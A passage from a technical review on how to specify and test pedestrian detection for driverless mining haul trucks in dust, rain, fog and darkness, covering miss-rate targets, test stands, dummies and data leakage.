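| Night operation | At least 5 lux on a person 68 m ahead, with no oncoming headlights |
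| Clean sensors | Every part of the camera and lidar windows passes at least 80% of the light, and the radar cover loses less than 1 dB one way |

If the dust entry allows too long an averaging time, it can miss short periods of dangerously low visibility. Suppose a roadside instrument records visibility of 1,000 metres for 50 seconds and then 20 metres for 10 seconds as a plume passes. Averaging the extinction coefficient over the minute gives a visibility of 109 metres, which satisfies the 100-metre limit, but a truck at 40 km/h travels 111 metres in the 10 seconds of low visibility. BSI requires anyone who specifies rainfall to state the time and area over which they averaged it, and dust needs the same rule.

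For a thermal camera or radar, the ODD needs information about the dust itself, such as particle size and moisture, as well as visibility. Similarly, according to Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021), physical properties of weather such as droplet size relate more directly to sensors, while visibility is easier to understand and more likely to appear in historical records. An ODD may need both, because neither can be reliably inferred from the other.

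ISO 28902, the standard for lidars that measure visibility, covers only visibilities from 30 to 2,000 metres. When dust cuts visibility below 30 metres, a mine would need another method, such as a lamp and a light meter placed a few metres apart.

The ODD should also cover dirt on the sensor. ISO 21448 includes the vehicle's own condition, such as its sensing capability, as well as the surroundings. If the ODD covers only the surroundings, a truck with a mud-covered lidar can still be within its permitted conditions on a clear day.

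ISO 34503 also lets builders link conditions, giving the example of a vehicle that may drive at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. The mining equivalent would link speed to visibility. The same share of light gets through 29 metres of dust when visibility is 43 metres as through 68 metres when visibility is 100 metres, so a truck slowed to 20 km/h could keep working in dust more than twice as thick.

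The ODD describes the conditions the truck can handle, but the mine will sometimes be dustier than the ODD allows. ISO 34503 calls the conditions at the site the "target operational domain" and requires extra measures wherever they exceed the ODD. The truck, or someone supervising it, must also notice when the truck is about to leave the ODD. Any dust limit in the ODD should therefore be measurable while the truck is running.

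### How many misses are tolerable?

The tolerable probability of a miss per encounter depends on three numbers:

p = A/(E × s)

A is the number of collisions with people per year that the mine will accept, E is the number of encounters per year, and s is the probability that no other safeguard prevents the collision after a miss.

A is the hardest of these to justify. ISO 21448 suggests deriving an acceptance criterion from accident statistics or from the principle of reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable. Western Australia's code compares driverless trucks with human drivers, but a single mine has too few collisions with pedestrians to calculate a reliable rate. Choosing A is therefore partly a judgement about acceptable risk, and the mine should record who made it and why.

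Suppose a mine with 50 trucks accepts one such collision in 1,000 years. If each truck encounters a person once a month, there are 600 encounters a year.

| Encounters per year | Missed encounters in which another safeguard prevents the collision | Tolerable miss probability |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | None | 1 in 600,000 |
| 600 | 90% | 1 in 60,000 |
| 600 | 99% | 1 in 6,000 |
| 6 | 90% | 1 in 600 |

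Raising the credit for other safeguards from 90% to 99% makes the detector's target ten times easier to meet, so the credit needs as much evidence as the detector's performance does. The credit is also likely to be lower in dust. A person who would step out of the way of a truck on a clear day may not see it coming through a dust cloud, and a supervisor watching a camera has the same difficulty.

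The mine can set separate targets for clear air and dust. Suppose 5% of encounters happen in dust and the mine allocates half of the total allowable risk to them. If other safeguards prevent 90% of the collisions that missed detections would otherwise cause in both conditions, the detector may miss 1 person in 6,000 in dust and 1 in 114,000 in clear air. If those safeguards prevent only half of such collisions in dust, the dust target tightens to 1 in 30,000.

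Splitting the risk makes the target in dust easier to meet, but the total risk then depends on how much dust the mine has. If the share of encounters in dust rises from 5% to 20%, and the 90% credit still holds, the total risk becomes 2.4 times the accepted level with no change in the detector. Splitting the risk also exposes people who usually work in dust to more risk per encounter than their colleagues. Requiring 1 in 60,000 in every condition avoids both problems and is the better choice where it is achievable. Where it isn't, the mine should consider narrowing the ODD before relaxing the target.

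### Why average precision answers a different question

Developers usually compare detectors by their average precision over a test set. A high score does not show that a detector meets a target like 1 in 60,000, partly because the test set's mix of conditions affects the score.

For example, suppose a test set has 9,500 images of people in clear air and 500 in dust. One detector finds 96% of the people in clear air and 10% in dust, or 9,170 in total. Another finds 91% in both, or 9,100. The first has the higher recall overall and is nearly useless in dust. (Recall keeps the arithmetic simple, but average precision can hide the same weakness.)

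Average precision also gives equal weight to a person 15 metres away and one 70 metres away, although a detection at 15 metres comes too late to stop the truck. It can be too strict, because it counts a detection as wrong if the box overlaps the person too little, even when the box would still make the truck brake.

### From encounters to single images

Developers usually train and test the network on single images, so they also want to know how often it may miss a person in one image. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives such a figure for a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. A neural network looks for the sign in each image, and ordinary software confirms the sign if the network detects it in enough images.

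Aviation sets a maximum probability for each kind of failure according to its severity. An earlier safety assessment of the system had set the maximum probability of missing a sign at 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. With an average of two signs per flight, the limit for each sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 5,000.

The aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, brakes at 6 m/s² and must detect the sign from up to 85 metres away, and the pilot takes 3 seconds to react. Together with the camera's detection rate, these figures give the network 12 images in which to detect the sign. The software confirms a sign if at least 6 of the 12 contain a detection, so the system fails if the network misses 7 or more. If each image has the same independent probability q of a miss, the probability of failure is

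P(failure) = Σ C(12, k) qᵏ(1 − q)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from 12. The result reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when q is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement slightly lower, at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that finds the sign in only 90% of images would therefore be good enough to miss no more than 1 sign in 20,000.

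This depends on the images being independent, but successive images of one sign are not. Pai acknowledges this and argues that assuming independence is acceptable for setting the requirements, but not for testing whether a system meets them.

A network can meet the requirement for individual images yet miss too many signs in dust, and only a test that counts whole encounters would reveal this. If a network misses the sign in 90% of images in dust and 5.8% in clear air, and one encounter in twenty happens in dust, it misses the sign in about 10% of images overall, as the requirement allows. But it fails to confirm nearly every sign in dust, so it misses about 5% of all signs, 250 times the limit.

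The formula gives a target for the haul truck that is far too easy to meet, and no mine should accept a detector on that basis. If the lidar can first detect a person at 100 metres, it makes about 29 sweeps before the truck is 68 metres away. If the tracker needs any three detections, and sweeps are independent, a detector could miss the person in 55% of sweeps and still meet the target of 1 in 60,000.

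The method still gives developers a useful figure to aim for during training, as long as acceptance of the system still depends on the encounter target. Pai's example is also easier than a mine because he assumes that the camera captures the scene faithfully and that nothing resembles the sign, and because the system only backs up a pilot who is already looking for signs.

### Does a target met in clear weather hold in rain?

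A developer whose detector has met a target in one condition may want to rely on that result in another. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether that is justified for lidar detectors on cars. They trained four networks on each of two public sets of road recordings, KITTI and nuScenes. They rated a detection as more uncertain when the four networks disagreed more about a car's position or were less confident that it existed. The system discarded any detection whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold.

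The target limited wrong detections to an average of 1% of the accepted detections in each frame, with stricter limits of 0.1% and 0.01%. Patel and Jung also tried looser limits of 5% and 10%. They chose the threshold using recordings from one condition, with a statistical method that keeps the chance of exceeding the limit below 5%. They then applied the same threshold in another condition and calculated a confidence interval for the share of wrong detections:

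- If the whole interval was within the limit, the target was "applicable" in the new condition.
- If the whole interval was above the limit, the target was "not applicable".
- If the interval straddled the limit, the result was "not determined".

The study compared near cars with distant ones, clear weather with rain, and nuScenes recordings with KITTI recordings, in both directions, using five random divisions of the data for each comparison. When every frame was treated as independent, one threshold transferred from nuScenes to KITTI failed the 1% target in all five divisions. There were also failures at 1% in some divisions when the distance changed. In rain there was no clear failure at 1%, but at the 10% limit at least one of the two uncertainty measures failed in four or more divisions.

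Where the 1% target held, the threshold accepted at most 29% of the correct detections, so the system met the target largely by discarding real cars. A limit on wrong detections does not measure this loss, so Patel and Jung call for a second target, a minimum share of real objects that must reach the vehicle's path planner.

The area under the ROC curve, a common summary score, measures how well the uncertainty values separate correct detections from wrong ones across all thresholds. Like average precision, it does not describe performance at the one threshold the vehicle uses. In one comparison, the score rose from 0.844 to 0.856 in rain, while the share of wrong detections at the chosen threshold rose from 9% to 17%.

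All these failures come from treating frames as independent. Frames from one recording show the same cars in the same weather, so Patel and Jung repeated the analysis with each recording as one unit. Only 5 of the 240 results were then conclusive, all "applicable" at the 10% limit. To show that a 1% limit holds in a condition, a developer needs at least 299 independent recordings to choose the threshold and 368 to test it, even if none contains a wrong detection. The nuScenes validation set has 150 recordings, of which 24 show rain in daylight. The study is therefore good evidence that counting frames overstates what a test has proved, but weaker evidence that rain makes the target fail.

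When a result is undetermined, Patel and Jung recommend treating the condition as unverified and recording more data. If the detector clearly falls short of the target, the developer can choose a new threshold for that condition, restrict the ODD or add another safeguard. Using a separate threshold for rain requires a reliable way to tell when it is raining.

The study did not cover dust or people on foot, so a mine would have to repeat it on its own roads, with better weather records. Patel and Jung had to classify a recording as rainy if its text description contained the word "rain", which does not show how heavy the rain was or whether it was falling or had only left the road wet. A mine that only labels its recordings "dusty" will have the same problem, which it can avoid by logging visibility alongside the lidar data from the start.

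## How is detection tested in real or artificial dust, rain and darkness?

In a physical detection test, testers place a dummy or a volunteer at a known position, measure visibility with an instrument, and record whether the object detection system reports the dummy or person. They usually treat the system as a black box, so the same test works for a learned detector and a hand-written rule.

They can run such a test at a fixed stand outdoors, in a chamber that makes its own weather, or on the working machine.

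| Place | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoor stand, over the seasons | Real combinations, such as fog at dawn with dirt on the lens | Nobody controls the weather, and a rare condition may not occur in the test year |
| Chamber | Testers can repeat the same fog for another detector | Short distances, and usually one kind of weather at a time |
| Working machine | Real mounting height, vibration and dust | Slow, expensive and hard to repeat |

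### A test stand on a farm

The most detailed outdoor method, Real Environment Detection Area (REDA), comes from German agricultural research. *Concept and Realization of a Novel Test Method* (Meltebrink, Ströer and colleagues, 2021) describes a test stand on a farm, between a silo and a field. The team wanted a sensor to protect people around a driverless feed mixer with a top speed of 2 metres per second. Eight manufacturers supplied 15 detection systems, including lidars, radars, ultrasonic sensors and 3D cameras, and each manufacturer adjusted its own systems to the conditions expected at the site.

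A measurement has four steps:

1. The manufacturer sets a specified detection area (SDA), the patch of ground in which its system must report a person.
2. A motorised gantry moves a dummy in and out of that area in zigzags, at up to 2.3 metres per second. A second gantry holds the sensors still or drives them at up to 2 metres per second.
3. Every 3 milliseconds, a computer logs both positions and whether the system is reporting an object. At 2 metres per second, that gives one point every 6 millimetres.
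4. Software plots the points by the dummy's position relative to the sensor. The connected region where the system reported an object is the REDA, which the team compares with the SDA.

One measurement can produce 25,000 points. A fence keeps everything except the dummy out of the area, so if the system reports an object while the dummy is outside, the weather is the likely cause.

The comparison needs a correction because every system takes time to react. *Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems* moves the boundary of the SDA by the distance that the dummy and sensor travel relative to each other during this delay:

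shift = relative speed × reaction time

When a dummy moves past a stationary sensor at 2.3 metres per second, a reaction time of 80 milliseconds shifts the boundary by 18 centimetres, and one of 320 milliseconds shifts it by 74 centimetres. The region corrected for this shift is the "expected" SDA. The correction is a fair way to assess the sensor, but it removes the delay from the results. A truck at 40 km/h travels 3.6 metres in 320 milliseconds, so its builder has to add the delay back when calculating the stopping distance.

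The method also discards every point in a narrow tolerance zone around the boundary, because a dummy has an irregular shape and nobody can be sure, near the edge, whether an arm was already inside.

A weather station and a visibility meter record the conditions during each measurement. The team sorts each condition into a class, using the Beaufort scale for wind and eight classes for visibility. Anyone choosing a sensor can then select all the measurements from one class, such as a particular thickness of fog.

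### What the three scores mean

Once the boundary is corrected, each remaining point belongs in one of four boxes.

| | Dummy inside the expected area | Dummy outside it |
|---|---|---|
| System reports an object | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
| System reports nothing | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The scores follow from the counts:

Reliability = TP/(TP + FN)

Availability = TN/(TN + FP)

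Usability = (TP + TN)/(TP + TN + FP + FN)

Reliability is recall, calculated from logged points. Availability falls when the system reports objects that are not in its area, which on a real machine would cause unnecessary stops. Usability is the overall share of correct points. *Validation Scores to Evaluate the Detection Capability of Sensor Systems* illustrates these three scores with invented data that give 84.44% reliability, 90.96% availability and 88.67% usability.

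Usability is the least helpful of the three because it depends on where the dummy is during the test. The example's percentages are consistent only if about 35% of the points lie inside the area. A broken system that never reported anything would then score 65% for usability. If only 10% of the points were inside, the same system would score 90%.

Reliability is more useful, but it is not the probability of detecting a person in an encounter. Suppose the dummy crosses 3 metres of the area 100 times at 2.3 metres per second. One system detects it in every crossing, but about 0.2 seconds later than expected. Another detects it immediately in 84 crossings and not at all in the other 16. Both have a reliability of about 84%, although only the second ever misses the dummy completely. Testers could use the logged points to distinguish the two cases if they also counted crossings.

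False alarms can also raise the reliability score. If fog makes a lidar report an object continuously, every point inside the area counts as a true positive, so reliability is 100% while availability is zero. Meltebrink and colleagues deal with this by comparing the reported position with the dummy's real position, but some systems output only "object" or "no object", so they can't be checked this way. A machine that stops for any report is safe in such fog, but if the builder then adds a filter to prevent these stops, the earlier score is no evidence that the system ever detected the dummy.

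*Validation Scores* suggests that a future standard might require a reliability above 90% for Performance Level c, but no formula turns a share of logged points into dangerous failures per hour. A standard would also have to fix the dummy, its path and the weather, since changing any of them changes the score. (SICK, which employed most of the people behind the scores, also supplied the data.)

### Two hundred and fifty days of measurements

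The stand runs day and night. It starts a test every three hours, and starts extra ones when the weather station detects conditions such as rain or fog. Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues (2022), in *REDA*, report more than 6,000 measurements for each of the 15 systems over 250 days. (In this series, the computer logged a point every 6 milliseconds instead of every 3.)

The published results are examples, mostly from one lidar that scans in a flat plane. In one measurement, fog reduced visibility to less than 200 metres, though a person could still see across a football pitch. The lidar gave false alarms, reporting disturbances as well as the dummy, so its detection area grew well beyond the area its manufacturer had set. The two areas matched much better without fog.

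Shortening the lidar's reaction time from 320 to 80 milliseconds in the same weather also improved the match. But a shorter reaction time leaves less time to filter out momentary echoes, so 80 milliseconds could be the worse setting in a dust plume, even if it is better on a clear day.

You can't tell from the size of a detection area whether it has gaps. A radar and a stereo camera each covered 20 square metres, but the radar's area was in fragments. Meltebrink and colleagues measure fragmentation with compactness, 4π × area ÷ perimeter², which is 1 for a circle. The camera's area scored 0.82 and the radar's 0.16. They also overlay the areas from different kinds of weather to find the ground that the system can cover in all of them. For the flat-scanning lidar, fog reduced this common area the most.

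These results don't include a detection rate for each class of weather, which a mine would need most. The largest area the stand can test is 5.75 metres long, which is enough for a feed mixer, but a haul truck may need to detect a person 68 metres ahead. The stand also doesn't grade darkness well, because the station measures solar radiation, which is close to zero all night. A mine would need a light meter to distinguish a floodlit dump from an unlit ramp.

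### Fog on demand

Testers can control conditions in a chamber in ways they can't at an outdoor stand. For *Vision-Based Safety-Related Sensors in Low Visibility by Fog*, Kim and Sumi (2020) used an 11-metre-long chamber with 24 spray units and adjustable lighting at a Japanese test facility. They thickened the fog until visibility fell to 1 metre and then let it clear. Four 3D cameras faced a black cylinder and a white one, both less than 3 metres away. The table gives the lowest visibility at which each camera detected them.

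| Camera | White cylinder | Black cylinder |
|---|---|---|
| Time of flight, first model | 40 m | 544 m |
| Time of flight, second model | 75 m | 380 m |
| Projected light pattern | 9 m | 60 m |
| Stereo (two ordinary lenses) | 9 m | 15 m |

Like lidars, time-of-flight cameras measure distance by timing how long the light they emit takes to return. One such camera stopped detecting a black object 3 metres away when a person could still see half a kilometre.

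The cameras also failed in different ways. In thick fog, the time-of-flight cameras reported the fog itself as an object, which would stop a robot. The other two reported nothing, so the robot would have driven on. The stereo camera worked in thicker fog than the others but was more dangerous once it failed. A test that recorded only the visibility at which each camera failed would not have shown this danger.

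### Minimum Object-detectable Transmittance

A test result such as "detects a person at 50 metres' visibility" is incomplete unless it also gives the distance to the person. *Evaluation of Detection Performance for Safety-Related Sensors in Low-Visibility Environments* (Sumi, Kim and Kodama, 2021) proposed a measure that includes this distance, called Minimum Object-detectable Transmittance (MOT). MOT is the minimum fraction of light that must get through between the sensor and a specified object, at a stated distance, for the sensor to detect it, so a lower MOT is better.

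Sumi and colleagues object to visibility as a measure because meteorologists designed it for human eyes. That is also why the 5% and 2% conventions give different visibility figures for the same air.

The objection is more about clarity than physics. Once the convention is fixed, anyone can convert visibility V into the transmittance over a distance d, which is about exp(−3d/V). In dust with 100 metres' visibility, 13% of the light remains after 68 metres. A truck that has to detect a person at 68 metres in that dust therefore needs a system whose MOT at that distance is 13% or less. Stating the result this way also makes clear whether a limit refers to the one-way path or the round trip.

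An 11-metre chamber cannot directly test detection at 68 metres. Testers could thicken the fog until only 13% of the light gets through 10 metres, but a lidar echo from 10 metres is about 46 times as strong as one from 68 metres with the same loss of light, and far more of the lidar's pulses hit the dummy. A system could therefore pass at 10 metres and fail at 68, so an MOT holds only for the distance at which it was measured.

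### Why millimetres of rain are a poor measure

*Impact of Rainfall on the Detection Performance of Non-Contact Safety Sensors* (2024) extends the Japanese work to rain. The tests used a rain simulator with 2,176 nozzles mounted 16 metres above the ground. Four depth cameras, sheltered by a tent, faced a wet, matt black plate 20 centimetres wide, the smallest human torso width assumed in a safety standard.

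| Rain setting | Light surviving 5 m | Visibility | Detection of the plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 mm/h, mostly fine drops | 79.8% | 67 m | No camera detected it |
| 80 mm/h | 92.4% | 190 m | Varied; one camera barely affected |
| 200 mm/h, with many fine drops | 71.2% | 44 m | Close to zero for all cameras |
| 300 mm/h, mostly large drops | 86.6% | 104 m | Varied; one camera barely affected |

Every camera failed in the lightest rain, but the heaviest rain affected them much less. A litre of water blocks far more light as drizzle than as large drops because the smaller drops have a greater total cross-section. The team calculated that rain made only of 1-millimetre drops would have to fall at 216 mm/h to block as much light as the 45 mm/h setting.

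Transmittance predicts detection much better than rainfall does, but not perfectly. Two of the cameras detected the plate more often at 300 mm/h than at 80 mm/h, even though slightly less light got through at the higher rate. The team had placed the plate as far away as each camera could detect it in dry conditions, so that any loss of detection would show. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which rain is worst for detection, but it doesn't show how often a camera would miss a person at an ordinary working distance.

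A mine's operational design domain (ODD) therefore needs to specify its rain limit by visibility or transmittance as well as in millimetres per hour. A truck cleared for 2.5 mm/h based on a test with large drops could meet drizzle that falls at a lower rate but reduces visibility more.

In *Evaluation Technology for Human Detection Performance of Non-contact Safety Sensors*, Sumi (2022) reports that the software for judging detections is public, and describes smaller equipment for simulating snow and drizzle. Other laboratories can therefore count detections in the same way, even if they cannot reproduce the rain.

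### Lidar and radar aimed at a dummy

Plates and cylinders are easy to standardise but do not resemble people. Weihmayr, Sezgin and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection*, put an adult dummy at eight distances from 3 to 44 metres in a German vehicle test hall. A car's lidar and radar recorded it for five seconds at a time in rain of 16 and 98 mm/h and in fog with visibilities of 20 and 6 metres. The lidar counted as detecting the dummy if it returned at least ten points on average, and the radar if it returned at least one recurring point.

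Fog degraded the lidar far more than the radar, as expected from the physics. Rain affected both, and according to the team's attenuation model it weakened the radar slightly more than the lidar in relative terms. The experiment measured whether the sensors returned enough points but did not include a learned detector, so a network might still have missed the dummy even with ten points on it.

Weihmayr and colleagues repeated each lidar measurement without the dummy and subtracted the points that fog or rain alone had produced. They did not do this for the radar because it had seemed robust. But in the heaviest rain, the radar returned more points than expected out to 15 metres. Some of them probably came from the rain, and under the one-point rule they would have counted as a person. Runs without the dummy take little effort, and a test in dust should include them for every sensor.

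Even in a fog chamber set to 20 metres' visibility, the actual visibility varied between 17 and 23 metres. The light returning to a lidar from a person 20 metres away changes about sixfold over that range, so testers need to log visibility throughout a run instead of quoting the setting.

Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *A Benchmark for Lidar Sensors in Fog*, measured how far away four vehicle lidars could detect a panel that reflected 90% of the light in a fog chamber in France. With visibility below 40 metres, every lidar stopped detecting the panel well short of 25 metres. The panel had become wet, which can make it shinier, so they regard these distances as an upper bound. All four lidars are old models, but newer ones lose light in fog in the same way.

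### How IEC TS 62998 uses such tests

Black-box tests can be used in certification under IEC TS 62998-1 because it treats the sensing unit, processing unit and output as a single system to validate. *Validation Scores* notes that the REDA stand suits this approach because its computer replaces the machine's controller and receives the same signal the machine would act on. The builder can then use the results to argue for a performance class. The companion report, IEC TR 62998-2, includes outdoor examples such as a mail-delivery robot. Kim and Sumi based their fog tests on a robot of this kind, which weighs 30 kilograms and moves at up to 0.7 metres per second.

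The specification's weakness is how it describes the environment. For outdoor conditions it refers to another series, IEC 60721, which classifies climates by how hard they are on equipment. According to *Impact of Rainfall*, the series includes short bursts of rain at 360 mm/h but gives neither drop size nor visibility. Such a category helps an engineer choose a waterproof housing, but a sensor could pass a test at 360 mm/h with large drops and still fail to detect objects in drizzle.

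A mine that accepts a performance class as evidence should therefore ask for the transmittance, distance and dummy behind it.

### The sand pit at Nivelstein

The one public mining project that resembles the farm stand is a fixed stand that RWTH Aachen University built in the Nivelstein quartz sand pit in Germany to test sensors all year round. Ede, Pekarski and colleagues describe it in *Safety Requirements for Mixed-Traffic Operation of Autonomous Haulage Systems in Surface Mining*. They write that the industry does not fully understand how mine conditions affect detection and has no standard way to test it.

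The related RWTH Aachen project, *EgaRoh.CASmin*, tests lidars, radars and cameras in a working mine and aims to produce an objective way to compare whole detection systems. According to the project's description, without a performance specification nobody can certify a machine based on its detection, so driverless machines still depend on measures such as zones closed to people. The project also plans to check simulated dust and weather against measurements from the stand.

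The project description gives aims and methods but no detection rates, so Nivelstein cannot yet support a claim about any detector. Mines elsewhere will also need to apply its future results with care, because quartz sand is pale, while coal and many iron ores are dark. A fixed stand does not drive through its own dust, so the team would have to wait for a loader or the wind to raise some. A plume may pass in seconds, so the stand needs to record continuously or react within a second or two.

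### Tests on the truck itself

Meltebrink and colleagues call validation on the actual vehicle "absolutely necessary" after a test stand has helped to choose the sensor. A haul truck adds problems that no stand reproduces. Otsuki and colleagues list strong vibration, which distorts lidar scans, and blind spots around the large body. Crews also often have to take big trucks apart to move them by road, then refit the sensors on site, perhaps in slightly different positions. A factory test does not cover such changes, for example a lidar that now points two degrees too high.

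Otsuki and colleagues also found a fault in clear air that could matter more in dust. Their software removes the ground from the lidar data before detecting objects. On rough terrain, the standard filter for road vehicles wrongly labelled parts of a mannequin and a vehicle as ground, while a newer filter kept both. If dust has already reduced a person to four or five lidar points, losing two more to the ground filter could cause a miss. Only a test of the whole system, on terrain like the mine's, would reveal this combined effect of dust and filtering.

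Mounting height particularly affects learned detectors. *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (2026) found that publicly released detectors missed far more of the people below the crane than versions retrained on overhead data. A truck's sensors don't point straight down, but they can sit several metres higher than a car's, so a detector trained on recordings from cars needs to be tested at the height where it will be used before anyone relies on it.

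A good truck test would count encounters, in each of which the truck drives at 40 km/h towards a dummy while a second vehicle raises dust between them and instruments along the road record the transmittance. The testers would measure the distance at which the truck confirms the dummy and count anything below the required 68 metres as a miss. At night, they would add headlights and record the light falling on the dummy. A few dozen runs could expose a serious weakness but could not demonstrate a miss rate of 1 in 60,000.

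### Can fog stand in for mineral dust?

Most test chambers make fog or rain, because they serve road vehicles and outdoor robots. *Innovation of Fog Emulation Technology* (Nakayama, Yoshimi and Hineno, 2026) describes a new Japanese facility for automated road vehicles and names fog, rain, light and snow as conditions that such vehicles must handle. A mine can apply results from these chambers only if fog affects a detector in the same way as dust.

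*Impact of Rainfall* proposes transmittance as a common measure of light loss for cameras and lidars in all weather, possibly including sand dust, but notes that the effect on a sensor can vary considerably with the type of particle.

Bijelic and colleagues compared fogs of small and large droplets at the same visibility. At about 13 metres' visibility, all four lidars performed worse in the small droplets, but in thinner fog they performed as well or better in the small droplets than in the large ones. If droplet size alone can change the result, mineral particles with other shapes and colours can too. Water absorbs very little of a lidar's light and scatters nearly all of it, so fog produces strong false echoes. Coal dust absorbs much more, so at the same transmittance it should produce weaker false echoes. Pale quartz dust probably behaves more like fog.

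Chamber fog also differs from dust in shape. Operators try to keep the fog uniform, while the plume behind a truck has a sharp, moving edge. Fog wets the dummy, whereas dust coats it. A learned camera detector may also respond to the brown tint of a dust cloud, which white fog lacks. Fog is the poorest substitute for dust when testing thermal cameras, because their performance depends heavily on particle size.

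Fog tests are therefore good for rejecting systems. A detector that misses a dark dummy in light fog is unlikely to do better in dust of the same transmittance, and the way it fails is informative. But a mine should set its dust limit from measurements in its own dust, not from a fog test. The University of Waterloo's trial in a closed truck trailer showed that such measurements are feasible over short distances. Coal mines face an added risk because a dense cloud of coal dust can explode in a closed space.

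### Can a dummy stand in for a worker?

Testers need dummies because it would be unsafe to put a volunteer in front of a moving haul truck in thick dust. A dummy's clothing can determine the test result. Meltebrink and colleagues started with a child dummy that Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, uses to test emergency braking. The standard for that dummy specifies clothing and skin that reflect 40–60% of near-infrared light. The standard for driverless industrial trucks requires a test object that reflects 2–6%, so the team dressed the dummy in black cotton that reflects less than 2%.

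A lidar receives ten times as much light from a surface that reflects 50% as from one that reflects 5%. An extra 38 metres of dust with 100 metres' visibility reduces the returning light by the same factor. A sensor could therefore appear to handle far thicker dust when tested with the car industry's dummy than with a worker in dark overalls.

High-visibility vests can make tests easier still, but distance and dust can reduce their effect. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) tested a lidar method that detects people by the reflective strips on their vests. It produced no false alarms from objects in the orchard, but its detection rate dropped beyond 3.6 metres, where the gaps between laser beams become too wide to guarantee that one hits a strip. On the Caterpillar lidar described in 2022, neighbouring pulses are about 5 centimetres apart at 12 metres, so beyond that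 distance a vertical strip 5 centimetres wide can fall between them. Because ore dust also dims the strips, a mine should test with a dirty vest and with no vest.

Clothing hardly matters for radar. Meltebrink and colleagues cite measurements at 24 GHz in which the child dummy reflected less than an adult man, so the dummy is a reasonably cautious choice for testing radar at that frequency. Most current vehicle radars work near 77 GHz, where the dummy would need a separate check. An unheated dummy is useless for testing thermal cameras, but none of the 15 systems on the farm stand was a thermal camera.

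A black acrylic plate is a fair test target for a system that reports any solid object, but a network trained to recognise people should ignore it. Testing that network requires a target, such as a dummy, that it responds to as it would to a person, and this response also has to be checked. If the developer trained the network on recordings of the dummy used in the test, the network may detect the dummy more reliably than it detects people.

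Testers can check this without putting anyone at risk by parking the truck, locking its brakes, and placing volunteers and the dummy in turn at the same spot in the same thin dust, standing, kneeling and lying down. If the system detects the dummy at a greater distance than the volunteers, the moving tests overstate how well it detects people, and the testers need a less conspicuous dummy.

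## What can recorded images, synthetic dust and simulation prove?

A few dozen test runs past a dummy cannot cover every combination of dust, light and posture. Labelled recordings from a mine can cover more, and engineers can test every new version of the detector on the same recordings. They can also add artificial dust to clear recordings or generate whole scenes in a simulator. In each case someone chose or invented the test data, so a high score is only as convincing as the reasons for thinking that the data resemble conditions in the mine.

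### Relevance, completeness, balance and accurate labels

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), a method for building safety arguments about learned components, sets four kinds of requirement for data.

Relevance means that the data match the place and the machine. One example in the guidance requires sensor positions representative of those on the vehicle, which rules out aerial views. Recordings from cars fail this requirement for a tall haul truck, and recordings from a pickup may fail it too, even if they come from the right mine.

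Completeness means that the data cover the range of conditions. The guidance gives the example of a road-sign detector, which has 16,856 combinations of conditions (43 signs × 7 times of day × 7 kinds of weather × 8 degrees of occlusion). A modest mining list of four visibility bands, four kinds of lighting, three postures, three kinds of clothing and four distances gives 576 combinations, or 5,760 encounters at ten per combination. Hardly any mine will collect data this complete. The guidance allows gaps if the developer finds them and explains why they do not undermine safety.

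Balance concerns how many samples each condition has. A dataset can include heavy dust but have so few samples of it that failures there barely change the overall score.

Accuracy mostly concerns labels, and dust can make them wrong. Annotators draw boxes around the people they can see. If dust hides somebody completely, the frame gets no box, and a detector that reports nothing is scored as correct. The score therefore leaves out the worst misses. To prevent this, testers must know where the person was from something other than the image, such as a satellite receiver worn by a volunteer. Even with good images, experts disagree enough about labels to affect results. The guidance cites a study in which a model's errors fell by 30% when three retinal specialists settled their labels by adjudication instead of majority vote.

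AMLAS also calls for three separate data sets. Developers use one to build the network and another to test it themselves. The third, the verification data, should contain realistic cases that could make the network fail, and developers should not know its details. Otherwise, a developer who learns that the network missed one kneeling surveyor can add that image to the training set and fix that miss, while the network still misses other kneeling people.

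### How near-identical frames inflate a score

An engineer might have 100 recorded encounters with people in dust, each 30 frames long, and randomly assign 80% of the 3,000 frames to the training set and 20% to the test set. Consecutive frames are almost identical, and a test frame from the middle of an encounter has a 96% chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one of its two neighbours in the training set.

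Suppose the network has partly memorised these scenes, so that it finds the person in 98% of test frames that have a neighbouring frame in the training set, but in only 60% of frames from encounters it was not trained on. Even if the remaining 4% of test frames count as new, the score is 0.96 × 98% + 0.04 × 60%, or about 96%. If the engineer had kept all the frames from each encounter in the same set, either training or test, the score would have been 60%, which is the detection rate the mine will get.

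Engineers call this leakage. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, measured it on 6,285 road images from seven drives. They trained a YOLOv7 detector on five drives, tested it on the other two, and then copied growing numbers of test images into the training set.

| Test images copied into training | Recall | Mean average precision (mAP) |
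|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 48.6% |
| 10% | 56% | 59.5% |
| 50% | 68% | 76.0% |
| All | 80% | 83.5% |

These were exact copies, which are a cruder fault than shuffled frames, but the second row is also evidence about near-copies. If the detector had found every object in the copied tenth of the frames and done no better on the rest, recall would have reached about 52%. It reached 56%, so the copies must also have helped the detector find objects in other frames from the same drives.

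Babu and colleagues then divided the KITTI road images by file number and found 851 pairs of training and test images with identical visual fingerprints. The first data set had none. The detector scored 85% on KITTI before they copied anything, though the score may be high partly because KITTI is easier.

Data leakage also happens in practice. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) quotes an engineer who pooled images from several vehicles and split them 70/30 at random. One warning sign was unexpectedly good performance in scenarios with little data. Interviewees in the design and verification groups had never come across a case of leakage, although verification should catch it.

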